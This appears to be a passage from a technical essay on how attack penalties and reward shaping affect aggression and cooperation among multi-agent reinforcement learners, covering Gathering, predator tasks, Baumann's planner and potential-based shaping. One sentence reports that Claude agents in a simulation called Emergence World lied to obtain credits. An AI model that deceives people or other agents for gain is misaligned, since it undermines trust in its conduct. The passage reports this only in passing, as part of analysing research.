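f ← f + α(r − f) if r > f, and otherwise f stays the same

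Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the partner joins one attempt in six and α is 0.1, on average at most 19 per cent of the gap between the starting estimate and the best result remains after 100 attempts. When an agent explores, it favors actions with high optimistic estimates instead of picking at random. Both predators therefore try to catch the prey more often, their attempts coincide more often, and the ordinary average rises too.

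Other kinds of added exploration did not have this effect. At a penalty of −4, Zhang and colleagues trained QMIX with random exploration, with noise added to its estimates, and with a bonus for situations it predicted poorly. All three versions ended in inaction. The agents needed to try the right actions at the same time, and general exploration did little to make that happen.

Weighted value estimates change how outcomes are averaged, without intervening in the partners' behavior. The older methods, CW-QMIX and OW-QMIX, give less weight to joint actions that look inferior, so when one agent tries to make a catch alone and fails, the estimated value of catching falls by less. But their way of identifying inferior joint actions is approximate and can be wrong. POW-QMIX, from Huang and colleagues, trains a separate network to identify joint actions that might be the best, and in their experiments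 the others had no effect on updates to the team's value estimate.

Of the methods Huang and colleagues tested, only POW-QMIX learned to hunt at every penalty. The same weighting also raised VDN's score from 0 to 40 at penalties of −4 and −5. To check whether the extra network had helped only by adding capacity, they enlarged the other methods' networks to match. That improved the older weighted methods, but QMIX still failed. So a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain QMIX's inactivity, though it may explain why small networks attacked less in Gathering.

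Communication lets an agent find out whether its partner will join, but it can backfire if each agent announces a plan and then changes it in response to the other's. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, give the example of two agents at a crossroads that both announce they will wait. Each then decides it is safe to go, and they collide.

Their solution is to send intentions in one direction only. A leader chooses an action, announces it and sticks to it, and then the follower chooses. The follower can learn to try a catch only when its leader does, so it no longer has to average over a random partner's actions. Once followers join reliably, the leader also benefits from attempting a catch, even though it has learned nothing about the follower's plans. Predators trained this way learned at every penalty in the main comparison. CommNet,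 an earlier method in which agents average one another's messages, failed at penalties of −1.25 and harsher.

Having a leader seems to matter more than which agent leads. At a penalty of −2.25, agents also solved the task when each announced its action to the next in a fixed order. They learned faster at first than agents using the learned hierarchy, which later overtook them. VDN without communication failed at that penalty.

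### How far this carries over to aggression

All these tasks are fully cooperative. The predators share every reward, and they are penalized for failed attempts to work together, not for harming a rival. The experiments therefore don't show that penalizing attacks makes agents less cooperative in general. In Gathering, agents cooperate by picking apples and not firing the beam. A penalty for firing wouldn't apply to either, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect such a penalty to stop them from cooperating.

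Penalizing aggression can also discourage cooperation when agents need the same action for both. For example, a "strike" action might injure a neighbor or, if two agents use it together, bring down large prey worth 10 points to each. If the designer deducts f points for every strike to reduce violence, a strike at the prey is worth 10q − f on average to each hunter, where q is the probability that the partner joins. Striking is then worthwhile only if q is above f/10, which is 0.2 for a penalty of 2 and 0.4 for a penalty of 4. These thresholds are higher than those for the same penalties in the predator experiments (0.17 and 0.29) because the penalty here also applies to successful hunts. Penalizing only strikes that hit another agent would discourage violence without discouraging the hunt, unless hunters often hit each other by accident.

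A simulated traffic experiment by Huang and colleagues comes somewhat closer to harm between agents. Vehicles learned to cross an intersection, where they had to drive on to make progress but risked a collision. Those trained with CW-QMIX learned policies that Huang and colleagues call overly conservative, and succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for POW-QMIX. The vehicles were still a team, however. Huang and colleagues also don't report results for different collision penalties, so the caution may have had causes other than the penalty.

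The remedies may carry over to rivals less well than the problem does. A predator can trust its leader's announcement because both receive the same reward, but a rival might gain by announcing a peaceful plan and then attacking. Optimism is also riskier among rivals. It helps the predators because their bad results mostly come from partners that haven't learned yet. Against an opponent that hits back, an agent that remembered only its best results would keep attacking after a few easy wins and discount the injuries that should deter it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it assumes full cooperation, and they leave other games to future work.

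Delaying the penalty might help in either setting. Suppose two agents in the penalty game have already learned to play Left and act at random one step in ten. Left remains better than Safe until k falls below about −278, whereas agents learning from scratch give up on Left at −8. This is only a calculation for one small game, but it agrees with the earlier finding that agents learned to avoid combat altogether when the penalty for it rose before they had learned their task. A designer who needs the penalty could let the agents learn to hunt together before introducing it.

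## How penalties change the behaviour being studied

A penalty for attacking can spoil an experiment on whether agents can overcome a social dilemma, even if it leaves them able to cooperate. A large enough penalty removes the dilemma, and the agents then hold fire simply because firing earns them less reward. The objection to cost-shaping is that researchers may report that agents solved a dilemma they never faced.

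### When the fee removes the dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a penalty f on each attack lowers the attacker's payoff by f. Holding fire still earns 3 against a peaceful partner and 0 against an attacker. If a share h of a large population attacks, attackers earn 2 − f − h more on average than agents that hold fire. Among self-interested agents, the share of attackers therefore settles at 2 − f when f is between 1 and 2, at 1 when f is lower, and at 0 when f is higher.

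| Fee f | Attacking a peaceful partner | Attacking an attacker | Resulting game | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% |
| 1.25 | 3.75 | −0.25 | Chicken | 75% |
| 1.75 | 3.25 | −0.75 | Chicken | 25% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | No dilemma | 0% |

At a fee of 2.5, not attacking is the better choice whatever the partner does. Agents that don't attack at that fee therefore show only that they can tell which of two actions earns more, which a researcher could learn by having a single agent choose between two levers. At fees between 1 and 2, the agents still face a dilemma, but the game is Chicken, so their cooperation isn't comparable with results from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

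A fee below 1 leaves each round a Prisoner's Dilemma but can still affect behaviour when the same agents meet repeatedly. If agents play grim trigger, attacking forever after a first attack, peace requires a discount factor γ ≥ (2 − f)/4, where f is the fee. That threshold is 0.5 without a fee and 0.3 with a fee of 0.8. Agents with a discount factor of 0.4 could therefore sustain peace with the 0.8 fee but not without a fee.

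In a simulated world, researchers can't work out these thresholds from the rules alone, but they can repeat Leibo and colleagues' payoff-table test with the fees subtracted. A fee doesn't always remove a dilemma, and some of Leibo and colleagues' own settings failed the test for one even though attacks were free. In those settings, either the agents had no motive of greed or fear, or mutual cooperation gave no higher payoff than mutual defection.

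Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, set out to remove the dilemma by adding a planning agent that watches two learners play and can raise or lower each one's reward by up to 3 points. Like LOLA, the planner anticipates the learners' next updates. It chooses its adjustments to increase their joint reward, not counting the adjustments themselves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the chance that both learners cooperated reached 98.7 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent without the planner. With the adjustments included, Baumann's measures of greed and fear both fell below zero, and Baumann concludes that the modified game "is no longer a social dilemma". That is a success for an engineer who wants cooperation, but it provides very little evidence about whether the learners could have cooperated on their own.

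### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

A designer might defend a penalty as a training aid that helps agents learn sooner what they would have learned anyway. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this defense holds for a single agent. The designer gives every state s of the world a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

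F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the discounted bonuses and deductions over the whole episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. Every policy starts from the same state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses without this form. For example, an agent that earns a point for each step toward a goal and loses nothing for stepping back can earn more by walking in circles.

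Suppose a penalty of this form gives an agent in Gathering a potential of −5 while its rival is out of play and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 4.95 points when it knocks out the rival. It then gains 0.05 points at each further step of the rival's absence and 5 points when the rival returns. Discounted to the moment of the attack, these gains are worth exactly 4.95 points. The penalty might slow an agent in learning that attacking is worthwhile, but once it has learned the full consequences, it has as much reason to attack as it would without the penalty.

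An agent never gets back the reward it loses to an ordinary attack penalty. The penalty also can't be written as a difference in potentials, because a shot that misses can leave the world exactly as it would have been if the agent had stood still. A difference in potentials would give both actions the same extra reward, but the penalty applies only to the shot. Ng and colleagues' result therefore doesn't support the claim that an attack penalty merely speeds up learning.

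Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of a game with several learners, however many of them receive it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the equilibria of at least one game. Such a reward can still leave a particular game's equilibria unchanged. For example, a fee of 0.5 in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves mutual attack as the only equilibrium. For a single agent, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task. A researcher who uses a flat fee therefore has to check its effect on the game being studied.

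Even when the equilibria are preserved, agents may reach a different one and so behave differently. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, one of two agents first chose between a safe option worth 9 points and a joint task, in which the agents earned 10 points if they picked the same action and lost 10 if they didn't. The agents learned under four reward schemes.

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
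| None | Matching actions 72% of the time |
| Potential that favors matching | Matching actions 100% of the time |
| Potential that favors mismatching | Safe option, never matching actions |
| Flat bonuses, including 30 points for a mismatch | Mismatched actions |

The flat bonuses made mismatching an equilibrium, which it is not in the original game. They included 10 points for starting the joint task, so a mismatch earned 30 points in total and a match earned 20. Even a potential that favored mismatching did not make it an equilibrium.

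This suggests a way to encourage peace without penalising attacks. When two agents meet repeatedly and can retaliate, peace and war may both be equilibria, and a suitable potential might lead learners to the peaceful one. If the agents settled there, that would show that peace can last when the environment doesn't penalise attacks, but not that agents can find it without help.

### Harms that carry no price

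Agents usually have more than one way to harm each other, and a fee normally applies to only one of them. In the earlier illustration from Gathering's scarcest world, an agent that removed a rival for 50 steps gained a net 7 apples, and the rival lost 10. Suppose the agent could instead block the rival's path to the apples. It would gain 4 apples and the rival would lose 8. Without a fee, the agent would attack. With a fee above 3 points per successful attack, it would do better to block, although attacking would remain profitable up to a fee of 7. The attack count would then fall to zero, but the rival's loss would fall by only a fifth.

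Agents that switch to a cheaper way of doing harm could easily appear restrained. If they stop attacking when the fee is still well below the level that makes attacks unprofitable, the fee alone doesn't seem to explain why they stopped, and they may have made such a switch.

The experiments offer only indirect evidence that penalising one harm makes agents switch to another. Perolat and colleagues' agents depleted the orchard more often when they couldn't tag each other, but overpicking was already profitable, so this wasn't a switch to a new harm. The Claude agents in Emergence World lied to get credits but never stole. Without a comparison town where theft was legal, we can't tell whether the ban on theft caused the lying.

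Baumann also tried the planning agent in the Coin Game, where it could observe everything and change each learner's reward by up to 1 point. After 250,000 episodes, the five runs showed some cooperation on average but varied widely. In one run, a learner earned less than zero, the expected reward if both had grabbed every coin. Baumann tentatively suggests that the planner rewarded or punished picking up coins of any color, not just the partner's, which left one learner collecting more coins overall. If so, the intervention shifted the losses onto one agent.

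A researcher can look for unpenalized harms without listing them in advance. In a simulation, the researcher can save the state of the world and run it forward twice, once with an agent acting normally and once with it standing still. The difference in the other agents' rewards measures how much the agent harmed or helped them, by whatever means. This would take many repetitions, because the other agents' behavior also changes, but it would detect a switch from shooting to blocking, which a count of attacks would miss.

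### When a fine becomes a price

With people, a fine can increase the behavior it is meant to discourage. In the best-known study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centers in Haifa. After four weeks of counting, they introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centers and used the other four as a comparison. Parents who were at least 10 minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time), added to their monthly bill. The centers withdrew the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for four more.

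| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals rose in all six centers, mostly over the first few weeks, and stayed high when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. The contract set a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who often came late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the fine was announced, parents had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The fine was also close to the going rate for the extra care, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

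Another common explanation is that paying for the extra time made parents feel less guilty about taking it. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) tested the finding by describing a similar situation to survey respondents. Fines reduced the lateness that respondents expected of themselves, and the effect disappeared when the fines were removed. In a 2019 conference abstract on the same project, Metcalf and colleagues also report no sign that fines changed respondents' moral view of lateness. They caution that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may misjudge what they would do at closing time. Still, a study of ten centers in one city is not enough to show that fines generally backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that they do. They expect a very large fine would have kept parents punctual.

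The two explanations depend on guilt and on fear of unknown consequences. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't begin with that fear, and it has no guilt unless the designer adds some. A fine only reduces its reward for firing, so a larger fine gives it less reason to fire. The day-care result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in Gathering.

The parents' response may be a better guide to language-model agents, which bring habits from earlier training and learn about a penalty by reading about it. An agent that would never have attacked might take "each attack uses 2 units of energy" to mean that attacking is acceptable. That is speculation, but it is easy to test on models that don't attack when there is no penalty, since any attacks that appear after the penalty is announced would resemble the parents' response. Wording alone may change how often a model attacks, so the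 test would also need a version of the announcement that mentions attacking and is the same length but includes no penalty.

### Taking the penalty away

Agents that remain peaceful after the fee is gone have not necessarily learned restraint. Baumann tested whether cooperation would last in three games by switching off the planner after 4,000 episodes and letting the learners continue for another 4,000. The figures are the average chance, over ten runs, that both learners cooperated.

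| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there even without the planner. The learners had failed to reach it by themselves, but temporary incentives were enough to get them there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation disappeared almost entirely.

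The middle result, an average of 53.8 per cent mutual cooperation, is higher than any equilibrium of Baumann's version of Chicken would give. In the two lopsided equilibria, the players never both cooperate. In the third, each cooperates two thirds of the time, so both do so in 44 per cent of rounds. At least some runs were therefore still changing when the test ended, and a longer test would probably have shown less cooperation.

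Cooperation in the Stag Hunt also doesn't count as restraint in the sense used here, because a player whose partner cooperated earned 3 points by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating would have meant giving up a gain, and the players defected. But Baumann's learners could not retaliate, because each had only a single number that set its probability of cooperating and no memory of earlier rounds. Agents that remembered earlier rounds might have kept cooperating, since the repeated game has a cooperative equilibrium if the players value future rewards enough.

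The planner first rewarded cooperation while it was rare, and later relied on punishing defection once defection was rare. The rewards and penalties it gave out therefore fell toward zero. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still collapsed without the penalty, so a researcher could not have judged the penalty's importance from how few fines appeared in the logs.

Agents can also stay peaceful after a penalty ends because their value estimates still reflect the penalty. Suppose a simple Q-learner with a peaceful partner has learned under a fee of 3 that attacking is worth 2 points and holding fire is worth 3. After the fee ends, attacking is worth 5. If the learner considers only immediate rewards and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, it needs four attacks before attacking looks better. Until then it attacks only when it acts at random, so the delay depends on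 how often it does so.

| Share of rounds with a random choice | Average rounds until the fourth attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80 |
| 1% | 800 |
| 0% | Never |

A test with frozen networks is even less informative, because if the agents don't observe the penalty, removing it cannot change their actions. The agents have to keep learning and exploring during the test, and the test has to run long enough for them to discover how much reward attacking now brings.

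The starting population can matter too, given the hysteresis on Zhao and colleagues' grid. When they also tried starting with a compact round patch of cooperators, the patch grew steadily at a punishment cost of 0.5. Their agents had learned to cooperate only where enough of their neighbours did. A researcher who removes a fee from an already peaceful population should therefore also place some of the trained agents among others that never faced the fee, because restraint that depends on peaceful neighbours may not last there.

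When a fee for attacking is removed from an environment with language-model agents, any mention of it also has to be removed from their instructions and saved notes. Otherwise, an agent may go on avoiding attacks because it still reads about the fee, just as Niranjani and colleagues' agents went on following rules that no longer suited the game.

### No environment is neutral

Defenders of penalties can reply that a world without penalties for attacking is artificial too. Animals that fight use energy and risk injury, and people who attack others may face revenge or prison. Baumann points to the police and the courts as institutions that change the incentives in the dilemma of living together peacefully. A researcher who studies such a society and leaves out the consequences of violence for attackers has also made a choice that affects the result.

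The zero point for a fee is arbitrary, so the same incentive can look like a penalty or a reward. In an episode of fixed length, subtracting 1 point for every step in which an agent shoots creates the same incentives as adding 1 point for every step in which it doesn't, because the two totals always differ by the length of the episode. An environment that gives agents points for "surviving peacefully" may therefore contain an attack fee, even if its designer never described it that way.

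Other settings can matter as much as a penalty for attacking. In Gathering, attacks never carried a penalty, but how long apples took to regrow and how long agents were removed from the game strongly affected how often agents attacked.

The reply is a sound answer to the demand for an environment where aggression has no built-in drawbacks, since aiming already takes time. But it doesn't justify an arbitrary penalty. A researcher who defends a penalty as realistic has to explain what it represents and why it has that size. For a fight between animals, a penalty based on injury may be a better model than a flat one.

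The lack of a neutral setting is also a reason to study several. Leibo and colleagues reported how aggression changed from one setting to another, without claiming to have found how aggressive agents naturally are. That comparison holds whichever setting someone considers normal. They suggest using the same method to simulate outside interventions in a social dilemma. To study a fee this way, researchers would need to vary it between runs, since a constant fee leaves nothing to compare.

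### An experiment that separates the explanations

The experiment should start with no penalty for attacking, in an environment that passes the payoff-table test for a dilemma. Without that baseline, the researcher can't tell whether there were any attacks for the penalty to prevent. The researcher then trains new agents under a range of penalties, some below and some above the level at which attacking should stop being worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, that level is about 3.5 points per shot for Gathering.

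Next, the researcher removes the penalty while the agents continue to learn. Throughout the experiment, the researcher also records harms that carry no penalty and counts cooperative acts separately from attacks. Each explanation for a low attack count then predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Attacks at zero fee | Attacks as the fee rises | Attacks after removal | Unpriced harms | Cooperative acts |
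|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee deters attacks | Common | Fall near the predicted fee | Return | Little change | Little change |
| Agents show restraint without a fee | Rare, although attacking would pay | Stay rare | Stay rare | Rare | Continue |
| The fee led agents to a peace they can keep | Common | Fall | Stay rare | Little change | Continue or increase |
| Agents switched to another harm | Common | Fall below the predicted fee | Return | Increase | May fall |
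| Agents became inactive | Common | Fall | Return slowly, if at all | Fall | Fall |

Real results will be messier, since a fee could deter some agents and make others inactive in the same run. The columns still rule out many explanations, but an attack count at a single fee fills only one cell of the table and is compatible with every row.

Gathering is well suited to measuring how a penalty for attacking affects aggression, but not how it affects cooperation, because cooperating there means little more than not firing. Cleanup would be better for measuring cooperation, since researchers can measure how much waste the agents remove. Wolfpack would also work if the hunters had a beam for driving each other off. In that version, a penalty that ended the shooting and left joint captures unchanged would have reduced aggression without suppressing cooperation. If joint captures disappeared too,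 the penalty would have done the kind of damage seen in the predator experiments.

The experiment would need more runs than usual. After Baumann switched off the planner in Chicken, the ten runs had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which leaves the average uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. If runs in the new experiment varied as much, reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take roughly 130 runs at each fee.
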